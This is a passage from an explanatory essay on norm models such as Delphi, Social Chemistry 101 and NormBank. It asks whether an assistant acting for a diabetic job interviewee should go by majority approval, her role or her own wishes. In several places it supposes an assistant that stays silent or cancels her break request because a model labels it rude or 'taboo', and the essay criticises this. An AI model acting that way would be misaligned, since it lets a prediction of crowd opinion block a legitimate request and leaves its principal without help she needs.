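# Role- and situation-conditioned norm models for judging a specific principal's actions

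## Approval by most people and the needs of one person

A norm model is a computer program that predicts whether people would find an action acceptable. It takes a short description, such as "mowing the lawn late at night", and returns a rating or a phrase like "it's rude". Researchers started training these models on large collections of human judgments around 2020, and some hoped that other AI systems could use them to follow ordinary manners and morals. Many norm models also consider where the action happens, who does it and how the people involved know one another. These details look especially useful for AI assistants that act for somebody, for example by writing messages or booking meetings, because the assistant could check what most people would think before it acts. It is harder to tell whether this check would help the assistant do what its own user needs.

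The principal is the person on whose behalf an assistant acts and whose needs it should serve. A social norm is a shared expectation about how people do or should behave in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares a system of norms to a grammar because it specifies what is acceptable in a group, although nobody designed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as rules about what is appropriate or forbidden "for various members in different situations". An acceptability prediction is a model's estimate of how people would judge an action. Conditioning means giving the model further facts, such as a role or a setting, on which that estimate then depends.

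### Four things a model might estimate

Suppose a job interviewee who uses insulin for diabetes is an hour into a video interview with a panel. The interview has overrun, and she hasn't had lunch. An AI assistant that manages her calendar and messages could ask the panel for a ten-minute break so that she can eat. A late meal can push the blood sugar of someone on insulin too low, which at first makes it hard to think and can become dangerous. A model might estimate four different things about the assistant's choice of whether to ask, and those estimates may conflict.

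Generic approval is the average or majority judgment of an action described without its circumstances. For example, nearly everyone would presumably approve of "asking for a break to eat."

If the setting is a job interview and the candidate wants the panel to stop, many people would find that awkward, and some would call it rude. This is situated approval, the average or majority verdict once the description includes a setting, roles or relationships. The verdict depends on which facts are included. If the same people learned that the candidate has diabetes, most of them would probably approve again. But that approval comes from an imagined audience that knows about the diabetes. The panel doesn't know, and the assistant could only inform them by disclosing her condition, which she may want to keep private.

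Whatever most people would think of the request, she may consider it proper, or she may find it mortifying and would rather struggle through her interview than have software interrupt it.

Her needs depend on facts that none of these verdicts includes: whether her blood sugar is falling, when she last ate, and whether she has glucose tablets with her. If she has tablets, she can fix the problem in a few seconds without asking anybody. If she has none and her blood sugar is dropping, she needs food, even if the panel would disapprove and she feels too embarrassed to ask. A legitimate need is an interest of the principal that an assistant may properly serve, within the law and the rights of others. Eating qualifies, but a "break" to look up answers to the panel's questions would not, however badly she wanted the job.

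### What people do and what people approve of

The word "norm" is also ambiguous in a way that particularly affects the first two estimates. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). People confuse the two because they usually coincide.

What people approve of can also differ from what they do, as littering experiments by Cialdini and his colleagues show. In the first, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windshield wiper. The experimenters had either cleaned the garage floor or covered it with litter. In the littered garage, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. Some drivers had just seen a confederate drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. The gap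 was wider among these drivers (54% against 6%) than among those who had seen no littering (32% against 14%). Americans disapproved of littering throughout, but the experimenters varied the evidence of what other people in that garage had done and how noticeable it was.

For the interviewee, the two kinds of norm plausibly conflict. Very few candidates stop a panel interview to eat, so a model that had learned what candidates do would mark the request as abnormal, but most interviewers might approve of it if asked. An assistant that mistakes an unusual request for an unacceptable one would keep quiet for a bad reason.

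Even a model of approval alone has two possible targets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person believes people ought to do from what that person believes others think people ought to do. In a survey that Dawes reported in 1972, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A model trained on their own answers would predict unanimous approval, while one trained on their guesses would predict an even split. The interviewee could likewise fear disapproval from a panel in which nobody would mind.

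### Delphi and the population it polled

The best-known early attempt to predict this kind of approval is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021 as a paper and a public demo. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) takes its underlying idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 presenting many moral cases to many people and looking for the patterns their judgments share, to filter out personal quirks. That filtering makes sense for someone who wants a general theory of ethics, but an assistant with one principal has to get some of that person's quirks right.

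The training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments from existing datasets. (NormBank, which ties norms to stated settings and roles, is a different dataset.) Most of the material comes from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of short rules of thumb about everyday life. The rest includes brief stories with a moral and an immoral action, scenarios chosen because they are uncontroversial, and social media posts that crowdworkers had labeled for offensiveness. Jiang and colleagues also created examples by reversing rules, such as changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained the model to disagree with the reversed versions. They started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already tuned on commonsense questions and trained it to return a label (positive, negative, or a matter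 of discretion) and a phrase.

Delphi scored 92.8% on examples it had not seen, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 60.2%, but the two scores were measured differently. Delphi's figure averages two human evaluations, in which three crowdworkers per example decided by majority whether the model's phrase was plausible. GPT-3's figure matches the average of two automatic classification scores, and the model had no worked examples in its prompt. With thirty examples and the same human evaluation as Delphi, GPT-3 reached 82.8%, so ten points is the fairer estimate of Delphi's lead. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. All of these models are old now, and their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems predict a consensus.

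Given only an action, Delphi predicts whether people in general would approve of it. If the user also types in the circumstances, its judgment can reflect them. For instance, it returned a negative judgment for mowing the lawn at night, but not when the input said the person lived in the middle of nowhere. On 259 actions that Jiang and colleagues had varied by hand in this way, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best. But its output also changed with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether someone practiced drums at 12:15pm ("okay") or 12:30pm ("rude").

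Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a model with a perfect score on such a test could at most reproduce the distribution of judgments found by polling the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Two of their other criticisms apply directly to the interviewee. Delphi's inputs mostly leave out who is acting, so its verdicts apply to any arbitrary person. Its training also mixes moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. If it returned "bad" for skipping lunch on insulin, an assistant couldn't tell whether that was a health warning or a moral criticism.

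*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the critique, explains why averaging doesn't fix the method. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is close to the true weight because the ox has a weight and people's errors cancel out. Moral questions don't have an answer that anyone can measure, so the average of many judgments may just be the majority's opinion, including its prejudices.

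*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) provides some evidence for the mimicry claim. The researchers gave Delphi adapted versions of standard morality questionnaires. Its answers gave most weight to individual autonomy, and to care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists find the emphasis on autonomy among younger Americans and the preference for care and fairness among American liberals, and US crowdworkers tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. The method was rough, though. In initial trials, Delphi's answers agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire, however the researchers reworded it, so they had to infer its priorities from its responses to mildly opposed statements.

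Jiang and colleagues replied to the critique by name in a revised version of their paper, arguing mainly that "normative" has two meanings. In philosophy it describes claims about how people ought to act, while in social science it can describe what is dominant in a population. They said Delphi is normative only in the second sense, much as the World Values Survey reports moral opinions in many countries without endorsing them. They also denied that a model trained on conflicting judgments is useless as a starting point for ethics, since moral philosophers routinely work from conflicting intuitions toward consistent principles, but they admitted that Delphi doesn't do that work itself. By 2025 they were describing the model more narrowly, as a predictor of US participants' judgments, with data mostly from educated white crowdworkers. They wrote that it "certainly is not ready" to guide people's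 everyday ethical decisions.

Comparing the model to a survey is a decent answer to the accusation of preaching, but it concedes the accusation of mimicry, because a survey also only reports what its respondents think. The comparison also fails as a defense once an assistant acts on the model's output. If the assistant keeps silent in the interview because a model returned "it's rude", it is using a report of other people's opinions to make a decision about the interviewee. Jiang and colleagues themselves opposed that use.

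### Why a better average can be worse for one person

Delphi's test takes its answer key from majority votes, so the score ignores the views of people who disagreed with the majority. Delphi's critics could have made more of this flaw. Algebra shows what is lost and how much of it conditioning on the situation can recover.

Suppose people rate how acceptable it is for a job candidate to ask for a break to eat, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Write *Y* for the rating that a randomly chosen person gives in a randomly chosen situation *S*. Write *μ* for the average of all ratings, and *m(S)* for the average within situation *S*. A flawless generic model predicts *μ* every time, and a flawless situated model predicts *m(S)*. The generic model's error for any individual verdict has two pieces:

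*Y* − *μ* = (*Y* − *m(S)*) + (*m(S)* − *μ*)

The first bracket is how far this person departs from others who judge the same situation. The second is how far the situation departs from the overall average. Square both sides and take the average over people and situations. Squaring produces a cross term, twice the product of the two brackets, but it averages to zero: within any one situation the second bracket is a constant, and the first bracket averages to zero by the definition of *m(S)*. That leaves

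average of (*Y* − *μ*)² = average of (*Y* − *m(S)*)² + average of (*m(S)* − *μ*)²

The left side is the generic model's average squared gap. On the right, the first term is disagreement between people within a situation and the second is the difference between situations. Switching to the situated model removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. More facts about the scene, such as the candidate's diabetes, divide the situations more finely and may shrink the first term. But people looking at an identical scene can still disagree, and only facts about the person judging will help predict those differences.

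Suppose, using invented numbers, that two situations are equally common. In one, the candidate asks during a full day of interviews with gaps between them, and the mean rating is 6. In the other, the candidate interrupts a single panel interview, and the mean is 2. The variance between people is 4 in each situation. The overall mean is 4, which is 2 points from each situation's mean, so the difference between situations adds 2² = 4 to the variance between people. The generic model's average squared gap is therefore 8. Conditioning on the situation reduces it to 4.

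The interviewee in the panel interview rates the request 6. The generic prediction of 4 is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, while the situated prediction of 2 is off by 4, for a squared error of 16. Conditioning therefore quadruples her squared error, even though it halves the average error.

Ten imaginary raters of the panel interview, chosen to have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, show how both can happen at once:

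| Rating | Number of people | Squared gap from generic prediction (4) | Squared gap from situated prediction (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 (the interviewee) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | | 8 | 4 |

Conditioning moved the prediction from 4 to 2, much closer to the ratings of the five people who strongly disapprove. It is no closer to or further from the three people at 3, and it is further from anyone above 3. The interviewee disagrees with most people about this situation, so the better a model captures most people's views, the further it gets from hers, even though it has made no mistake. This may not even out over time. If she would give a 6 in both situations, because she thinks eating when you need to is fine anywhere, her average squared gap across the two rises from 4 to 8 (16 in the panel interview, 0 in the full day).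 The halving holds for a person drawn at random, but an assistant serves the same principal every day.

All of these figures, including the ones about her alone, compare a prediction with a rating of acceptability, so none of them measures need. If she had eaten a sandwich just before the call, she would need no break, but she would still rate the request a 6 and every number above would stay the same. If she were shyer and rated it a 1, the situated prediction would be nearly perfect, with a squared gap of 1, even as her blood sugar kept falling. Even a model that predicted her rating exactly would not give the assistant her glucose reading, the time of her last meal, or any idea of whether she would accept the panel learning about her diabetes in exchange for ten minutes and some food.

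There are three views on what should determine whether the assistant asks for a break on the principal's behalf. One is that it should depend on the situation, because the same request is ordinary on a day with gaps between interviews and jarring in the middle of a panel. Another is that it should depend on the principal's role, because a candidate or a patient has particular claims and duties that don't depend on how many onlookers approve. The third is that the principal should decide, within the law and the rights of others, so the assistant should ask for the break if she has allowed it to and otherwise leave the asking to her.

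## The case for tying norms to situations: Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank

Anyone who judges an action without knowing the circumstances has to imagine some. Most people who hear "breathing heavily" probably picture a stranger doing it too close to them. Delphi, the approval predictor from 2021, rated it inappropriate, along with yelling and clenching your fists, and asking someone personal questions about their sex life. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a situation in which each behavior is ordinary. An athlete breathes heavily while running on a track, a guest yells and clenches their fists on a roller coaster, and a doctor asks about a patient's sex life during a routine checkup.

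Even a model that exactly reproduced the public's answer to "asking for a break to eat" would give the same answer for a candidate with an hour free between interviews, a candidate facing a panel and a surgeon in the middle of an operation. An assistant never faces the generic question, because every message it might send goes to particular people at a particular moment. Approval in the specific situation should also matter to someone who thinks the principal ought to have the last word. An interviewee deciding for herself whether to ask would want to know how interview panels tend to take such a request, which she couldn't learn from the fact that people approve of eating.

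Listing exceptions to the generic rule doesn't repair it, because the exceptions have exceptions of their own. The panel makes the interviewee's request awkward and her diabetes makes it acceptable again, but if she has glucose tablets on her desk and the interview ends in two minutes, many people would think she could wait. Each new fact can overturn the previous verdict, so the list of exceptions has no natural end.

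A norm is defeasible if a further fact can cancel or reverse its verdict. Computer scientists call reasoning "non-monotonic" when new information can cancel an old conclusion. In classical logic, by contrast, if A implies C, then A and B together still imply C, whatever B is. Ziems and colleagues give the example of dancing, which people permit in many casual settings and require of a professional dancer. In a hospital waiting room, dancing is acceptable for a small child but not for an adult visiting a dying relative.

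If circumstances can override a norm, a useful dataset has to show the same action judged differently in different circumstances. Social Chemistry 101 does this loosely, in ordinary sentences, and NormBank uses separate fields for the place, the people and what they are doing.

### Rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 are titles of posts from a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 come from another forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest are 30,000 sentences from short everyday stories and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind. They produced 292,000 rules averaging ten words, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

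Some language models of the time lacked this kind of knowledge. In lecture slides about the dataset, Forbes and colleagues showed how two of OpenAI's models continued a story that began with a roommate using the blender at 5am. GPT-2 XL had the narrator react with disbelief and then delight ("It was so amazing"). The larger, newer GPT-3 had the narrator bang on the door and yell for quiet. It had presumably learned this norm from ordinary text, without any training on the rules.

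Each rule applies to a particular character. To identify the characters, three workers mark the phrases in a situation that refer to people, and the researchers keep the longest of the three lists and add the narrator. Another worker later records which character should follow each rule. In the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me," the rules that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge apply to the narrator, while the rules against stealing and against betraying a friend apply to the friend.

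Labeling each rule with its target improves on giving each situation a single score. "Asking the panel to pause my interview so I can eat" might inspire the rule "It's rude to interrupt an interview", which targets the candidate, and the rule "You should offer people a break if you keep them through lunch", which targets the panel. A single score would blend the criticism of her with the criticism of them. But the target is the person who should obey the rule, who may not be the person it benefits. If the candidate's assistant looked up only the rules that target her, it would miss the rule about offering a break, which helps her most.

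Workers then split each rule into an action and a judgment and label it along 12 dimensions, including legality and the moral values involved. Three bear directly on approval. The social judgment label runs from "very bad" to "very good" and records the opinion of whoever wrote the rule, even if the worker labeling it disagrees. Anticipated agreement is the share of people who would probably agree, in five bands from under 1% to over 90%. For cultural pressure, workers report how much pressure they or people they know feel about the action, from strong pressure against it to strong pressure for it.

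These labels are worth separating because moral judgment and social pressure do not always match in the data. Forbes and colleagues found that people feel strong pressure about some morally neutral actions and treat some morally good or bad ones as discretionary. The interviewee's request could easily be of the first kind. Hardly anyone would call it immoral to ask for food, but a candidate who wants the job may feel strong pressure not to. A model that returned only "bad" or "okay" could not represent that pressure separately from the moral judgment.

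Anticipated agreement is a guess about other people's opinions, though, so it can be wrong, as the landlords' guesses about one another were. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to test how much the answers depended on the worker. Women, city dwellers and residents of Democratic-leaning states anticipated somewhat more agreement, but the effects were small. The whole pool had 137 workers, 89% of them white, and nearly all had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

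Forbes and colleagues associate cultural pressure with descriptive norms, but they use that term for what one is "socially influenced to do", whereas Cialdini and colleagues used it for what most people actually do. Pressure from family or community sounds more like an injunctive norm, since people usually feel it as a threat of disapproval. So an assistant couldn't learn from any of the three labels how often candidates ask for breaks.

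### What the rules leave out

Forbes and colleagues asked workers to explain the basics of good and bad conduct as if to a five-year-old, and to write rules that apply beyond the situation in front of them. "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" was too specific. For a situation about not tipping a cashier, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, and they preferred "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores." Rules also had to make sense without the situation that inspired them.

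That is sensible advice for teaching a model norms that carry over to new cases, but it removes detail that a principal may need. A worker who followed the instructions might turn the interviewee's predicament into "It's OK to ask for a break if you have a medical condition," which leaves out the insulin, the missed lunch and the overrunning panel. The dataset keeps the original situation next to the rule, but that situation is a post title or a single sentence from a story, which rarely contains much of this detail either.

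The categories have a similar slant. Forbes and colleagues wanted rules about morality and social norms more than practical advice or general truths, and they added a category label to tell these apart. Their example of a general truth is "It is good to eat when you are hungry," and their example of advice is "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes." They kept such statements in their experiments, but the two examples closest to the interviewee's health are of the kinds they wanted less.

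### How models learned from the rules

To train a model on this data, Forbes and colleagues wrote each record as a string of text and taught the model to continue it. Let *s* be the situation, *r* a rule and *b* the rule's labels, and let *p*(*r* | *s*) mean the probability of the rule given the situation. The models trained on five tasks at once:

- *p*(*r* | *s*): write a rule for a situation.
- *p*(*b* | *s*): predict the labels of a suitable rule without writing it.
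- *p*(*r* | *s*, *b*): write a rule that fits the situation and a given set of labels.
- *p*(*b* | *s*, *r*): label a rule that somebody else has written.
- *p*(*r*, *b* | *s*): choose the labels and write a rule to match.

A second group of models did the same with actions in place of rules. All of them used the standard objective of a language model. If *x* is the full string and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are its tokens (words or pieces of words), then

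*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

and training raises this product for the strings in the dataset. The situation stands on the "given" side in every task, so whatever the model writes depends on it. That makes Social Chemistry 101 a conditioned norm model in the full sense, although the condition is only a sentence long.

Writing a rule to fit given labels is the hardest task, because the model can't choose the labels. For one situation, it might have to produce an action that people consider bad, that about half of them would condemn, and that culture strongly discourages. Human raters scored from 0 to 1 how well the output matched each label, and the score is roughly the share of matches. As a baseline, the researchers drew rules at random from the dataset.

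| Label specified in advance | GPT-2 XL | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rule | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Judgment of the action | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Agreement with the judgment of the action | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whether the character is taking the action | 0.28 | 0.01 |

GPT-2 XL was the most consistent of the models at following labels. Its rules were relevant to the situation (2.65 on a scale from 1 to 3), and it clearly beat randomly drawn rules on judgment and cultural pressure. It did no better than random on how many people would agree with a rule. It also tied with random rules on legality, at 0.74, presumably because most everyday actions are legal. T5 wrote slightly more relevant rules but followed most of the labels less well.

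These results are dated, since all of the models are from 2020 or earlier and current ones follow instructions far better. The test also specified verdicts (how bad an action is, how widely it is condemned) rather than facts about a scene, so it measured only indirectly whether a model can account for several circumstances at once. It did show early on that a model could write a relevant rule and still be wrong about how many people accept it.

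Forbes and colleagues used their trained model to compare groups of people. They ran it on 50,000 political headlines, and it produced slightly more rules about care and fairness for left-leaning outlets and slightly more about loyalty and sanctity for right-leaning ones, which matches earlier findings in moral psychology. No correlation exceeded 0.07, but correlations that small can be statistically reliable with so many headlines. An assistant has only one interviewee, so it can't rely on errors averaging out.

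### Starting from the behavior

Workers who start from a story tend to write the norms that the story makes obvious. For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues instead gave workers a behavior and a setting and asked for circumstances in which the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. Workers had to think beyond the typical case to supply all three.

The circumstances follow a scheme called SCENE, short for "Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette." It borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of theater in which people play roles in front of an audience. A constraint is one stated fact about the scene, and SCENE sorts constraints into parts:

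| Part of the scene | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 129 kinds of place | cafe, airplane, casino |
| Environment | Country, time, weather, noise, crowding, formal restrictions | temperature is "freezing" |
| Role | 928 parts that people play in those places | barista, passenger, dentist |
| Attribute | Age, gender, religion, diet, medical condition, temporary states | condition is "hungry" |
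| Behavior | What someone is doing at the same time | "wear headphones", "checking in" |

The settings came from existing collections of common knowledge and movie scenes. GPT-3 suggested roles by completing phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:", and it suggested the behaviors too. Workers picked constraints from menus or typed their own. About 94% of the constraints they used fit the scheme, and for 69% the exact value was already on a menu.

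A worker might get the behavior "spit" and the setting "dentist's office." Spitting there is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or if the person is a patient AND is checking in. Constraints within one description are joined by AND, and a worker can offer several descriptions joined by OR. The qualification test for workers covered this distinction with a deliberately incorrect example, which said that eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected if the person is Jewish AND Hindu AND vegan AND vegetarian. The ANDs are wrong because hardly anyone is all four and any one of them would be enough.

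The finished dataset has 155,000 norms with an average of 2.63 constraints each. Roles and attributes are the most common kinds. Workers earned a bonus for each constraint they added, to encourage creativity, and this may explain some odd entries. Even when a norm has many constraints, they aren't necessarily the relevant ones. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, for example, walking on a country road is normal for someone who isn't naked and has none of nine medical problems, including malaria, Ebola and a broken leg.

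### The waiter and the soda

Ziems and colleagues use the example of a waiter to show why we can't simply combine verdicts on separate facts. It is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and for someone to drink soda while working, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

The puzzle arises because people imagine a different scene in each case. "A waiter drinking soda" suggests someone on a break or at home after a shift, while "drinking soda while working" suggests someone at a desk. Each judgment is reasonable for its scene, but a waiter who is working is in neither. Generic verdicts have the same weakness, and adding one circumstance doesn't fix it, because people fill in the rest of the scene from habit.

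The effect of one fact on whether an action is acceptable depends on which other facts hold, so a system of fixed penalty points doesn't work. Suppose being a waiter and being at work each add one point, and two points make drinking soda unacceptable. This gives the right answer for the waiter but fails for a professional taster at a soda company. Starting work changes drinking soda from okay to unexpected for the waiter, but from okay to expected for the taster. "At work" would have to add points for the waiter and remove them for the taster, so no fixed number of points can be correct for both.

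For this reason NormBank stores combinations, and a model trained on it has to learn how facts interact. The data can't cover every combination, since just 20 yes-or-no facts produce 2²⁰, or slightly more than a million, possible scenes. Ziems and colleagues accept this limit but hope that the shared structure will help a model extend what it has learned, for example from a working waiter to a working barista.

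### How well models learned NormBank

Ziems and colleagues tested this hope by training three small language models to label behaviors as expected, okay or unexpected. No pair of setting and behavior in the test had appeared in training. A model might have seen "drink beer" in other places, and other behaviors in arenas, but never "drink beer" in an arena. RoBERTa chose the right label 75.4% of the time, BERT 74.6% and ALBERT 71.0%. The version of RoBERTa they used had 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so its score reflects what a small model could do in 2023.

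Each label the model had to match was one worker's opinion, and other people often disagreed. When Ziems and colleagues showed entries from the dataset to outside evaluators, a majority judged only 55% of the situations correct, meaning that the listed conditions did produce the stated label. The 75.4% therefore measures how well the model predicted what NormBank's workers wrote, not how often it predicted what people in general would think.

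Some of the rejections came from evaluators who didn't know the custom in question. One worker marked honoring your ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, probably because they knew of a Cambodian tradition, but another, who apparently didn't, called it unexpected. Asking for unusual cases makes such disagreement more likely. Even so, the 55% figure is hard to reconcile with Ziems and colleagues' statement that NormBank's norms, unlike moral dilemmas, have an answer that a majority can agree on. Either conditioning on the situation left a great deal of disagreement, or the conditions that workers chose weren't the ones that mattered to everyone else.

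General-purpose models were already competitive at inventing situations. Given a setting, a behavior and a label, GPT-3 had to list conditions that would make the label true. Evaluators judged the situations from the later of two versions, prompted with seven examples, correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 55% for the human workers and 46% for the best model trained on NormBank. Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 did well partly by sticking to typical cases, which are easier to agree on. That would be a serious weakness in an assistant, which also has to handle unusual cases such as a diabetic candidate in an overrunning interview.

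The NormBank paper also tests whether training on NormBank helps with other tasks. It compares a RoBERTa model trained on NormBank and then on a new task with one trained only on the new task. Training on NormBank first raised accuracy from 68.3% to 68.7% on a test of moral verdicts about real-life anecdotes, and from 64.3% to 71.1% on a test that asks for a moral choice between two options.

Nearly all of the 6.8-point gain could be had without any fields for roles or settings. Training the same model first on Social IQa instead, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, brought it to 70.9%. NormBank also barely improved results on the anecdotes, where its detailed conditions might have been expected to help most.

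### The interviewee as a NormBank entry

If the interviewee's diabetes is type 1, her case could go into NormBank like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | apartment |
| Behavior | ask for a break to eat |
| Role | PERSON's role is "job candidate" |
| Attribute | PERSON's medical condition is "type 1 diabetes" |
| Concurrent behavior | PERSON's behavior is "being interviewed by video" |
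| Other people | OTHER's role is "interviewer" |
| Label | okay |

The label is a guess at what a worker would choose. Without the medical condition, the same worker might well choose "unexpected." NormBank works best on such pairs, where changing one fact changes the verdict. A generic model cannot represent the difference, and a rule of thumb might include it only by chance.

The entry also fits NormBank's format somewhat awkwardly. A setting in NormBank is a physical place, but a video interview happens in two places at once, and the norms of an apartment have little bearing on it. A worker would have to describe most of the situation in constraints typed by hand.

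Two real NormBank entries give opposite judgments about eating. It is "expected" for someone with type 1 diabetes at a casino buffet, but eating a pastry is "taboo" for a cafe server who is busy, working and hungry. The interviewee has the diner's medical condition and, like the server, is in the middle of something that other people want her to finish. A model could learn from these rows that illness can excuse eating and that duties can rule it out. Neither row shows which should take priority when both apply, and the answer plausibly depends on how low her blood sugar is. NormBank's menus let workers record "hungry" and a diagnosis. Workers could also type in a glucose reading, but few would think of it.

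The entry also doesn't specify who knows what. It lists her diabetes as a fact of the scene, so a prediction of "okay" would be the judgment expected from a panel that already knows about it.

Now suppose the assistant sends the request. NormBank's form distinguishes "the person performing the behavior" from "some other person." The assistant would be the performer, so the interviewee and her diabetes would be recorded under "some other person," along with the panel. An entry would then need to record that the assistant is asking *for her*, but the Hugging Face copy has no column for the person on whose behalf someone acts. Its nine columns hold the setting, the behavior, the constraints in several arrangements, the label and some bookkeeping.

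Some NormBank rows describe how people are related, such as one specifying that the relationship between two people kissing is not platonic. The wording of a behavior can also imply that somebody benefits, as in "provide wheelchair assistance." Since workers could invent constraints, a few may have typed something like "acting for a client." But such information appears only incidentally. Social Chemistry 101 has the same gap. Its column list on Hugging Face includes one field for the character a rule targets and another for the character involved in the action, but none for a beneficiary. A model trained on either dataset therefore gets no consistent information about how asking for yourself differs from asking for someone else.

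### What "expected" means

Each of NormBank's labels also mixes what people do with what they approve of, and an assistant needs to keep these apart. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" as required by duty or anticipated with high probability. "Unexpected" covers what is forbidden, stigmatized or taboo, and also what is merely very improbable. They chose this neutral language to describe observable social life without ruling on what people ought to do.

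The mixture appears in the data, where the copy on Hugging Face uses "taboo" in place of "unexpected." Behaviors labeled "taboo" include a bookkeeper fixing a broken appliance in a garage and someone who is not alive eating with their hands in an arena. Nobody would scold the bookkeeper, and the second behavior is impossible rather than rude. At the other end of the scale, it is "expected" that a woman in a banquet hall has long hair, which can only be a claim about frequency, and that someone with sleep apnea sleeps on their side, which looks like medical advice.

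This could harm the interviewee. A worker who followed the definitions could correctly mark her request "unexpected" only because such requests are rare, and the assistant would receive the label "taboo" and stay silent. The casino entry is just as hard to interpret. "Expected" might mean that diabetics usually eat at buffets or that a diabetic ought to eat, and only the second meaning would give the assistant a reason to speak up.

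NormBank's country field can also mislead. All of the workers were in the United States in 2022, but they could specify any country, so the entries about Japan record what people living in America believed about Japan. In one, a renter is expected to sit on the basement floor for a candlelit dinner. If the interviewee's panel were in Osaka, setting the country to Japan would make the prediction look better informed, but it might not be. Ziems and colleagues say the data should grow to include other cultures and later decades.

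### Generating the facts that matter

A fixed list of fields will sometimes omit the fact that determines whether an action is acceptable. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) criticize NormBank for forcing circumstances into set categories. To avoid this, they built delta-Rules-of-Thumb, a dataset of free-text contexts tailored to each action. They took 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101 and generated 578,000 contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, each with a reason. For example, "at a BBQ" makes setting a fire more acceptable, and "in a field of dry grass" makes it less so, because the fire is likely to get out of control.

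GPT-3 wrote the first batch of contexts. The researchers trained a filter on human ratings to discard bad ones, then trained a much smaller model on the rest. This model wrote further batches to train its successors, with the filter removing weak contexts and a second program removing near-duplicates. Human raters accepted 85.9% of the contexts in a sample of the final dataset. On new actions, they accepted 71% of the final model's top suggestions, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. The filter also scored the small model above GPT-4, by 86% to 77%, but this comparison favors the small model because the same filter had selected its training data.

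Unlike a bare verdict, this output could give an assistant a list of facts worth finding out before it acts. For "asking for a break", a good generator might list a medical condition as making the request more acceptable and wanting time to look up answers as making it less so. The assistant would still have to learn from the interviewee whether she has eaten and whether she has tablets. The list may also include irrelevant facts. One of the model's mistakes was to treat being in a relationship as morally relevant to staying up all night. Rao and colleagues also found signs of a Western outlook in the model's output. For "not having freedom of speech" in Japan or the United States, its top suggestion for making this less acceptable was a workplace setting, but its suggestions were different for China, India and several other countries.

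Rao and colleagues write that nobody should treat their data or models as direct moral advice. Ziems and colleagues rule out "prescriptive advice or personal guidance" and make users sign an agreement to that effect. But Ziems and colleagues also built NormBank with assistive AI in mind, and they warn that models that ignore situations altogether "may be just as hazardous, if not more." These positions are compatible if an assistant uses a situated prediction to estimate how the panel might react and relies on other sources to find out whether the interviewee needs to eat. An assistant that cancels the request because the model returned "taboo" is using the prediction as guidance, which the agreement prohibits.

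## The case for judging by the principal's role

NormBank records a role as a fact that helps predict people's reactions, but a role can also set a standard. A nurse who lets a patient go hungry has done her job badly even if nobody on the ward minds, but feeding patients isn't a visitor's job. Roles therefore help define which needs are legitimate. The patient may expect food from the nurse but has a much weaker claim on a visitor.

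An assistant's decision involves at least two roles. The principal's role is her position toward other people, such as interviewee, patient or parent. It shapes what they may expect of her and what she may claim from them. The assistant's role determines what the assistant owes her. People expect a defendant to sit quietly in court, but her lawyer would be useless if he followed the same expectation. Likewise, people expect a job candidate to keep to the panel's schedule, but that doesn't settle what her assistant should do when she hasn't had lunch.

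### Why satisfying preferences isn't enough

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that doing whatever the interviewee prefers, though a simpler standard for the assistant, is the wrong target for any AI system with broad responsibilities.

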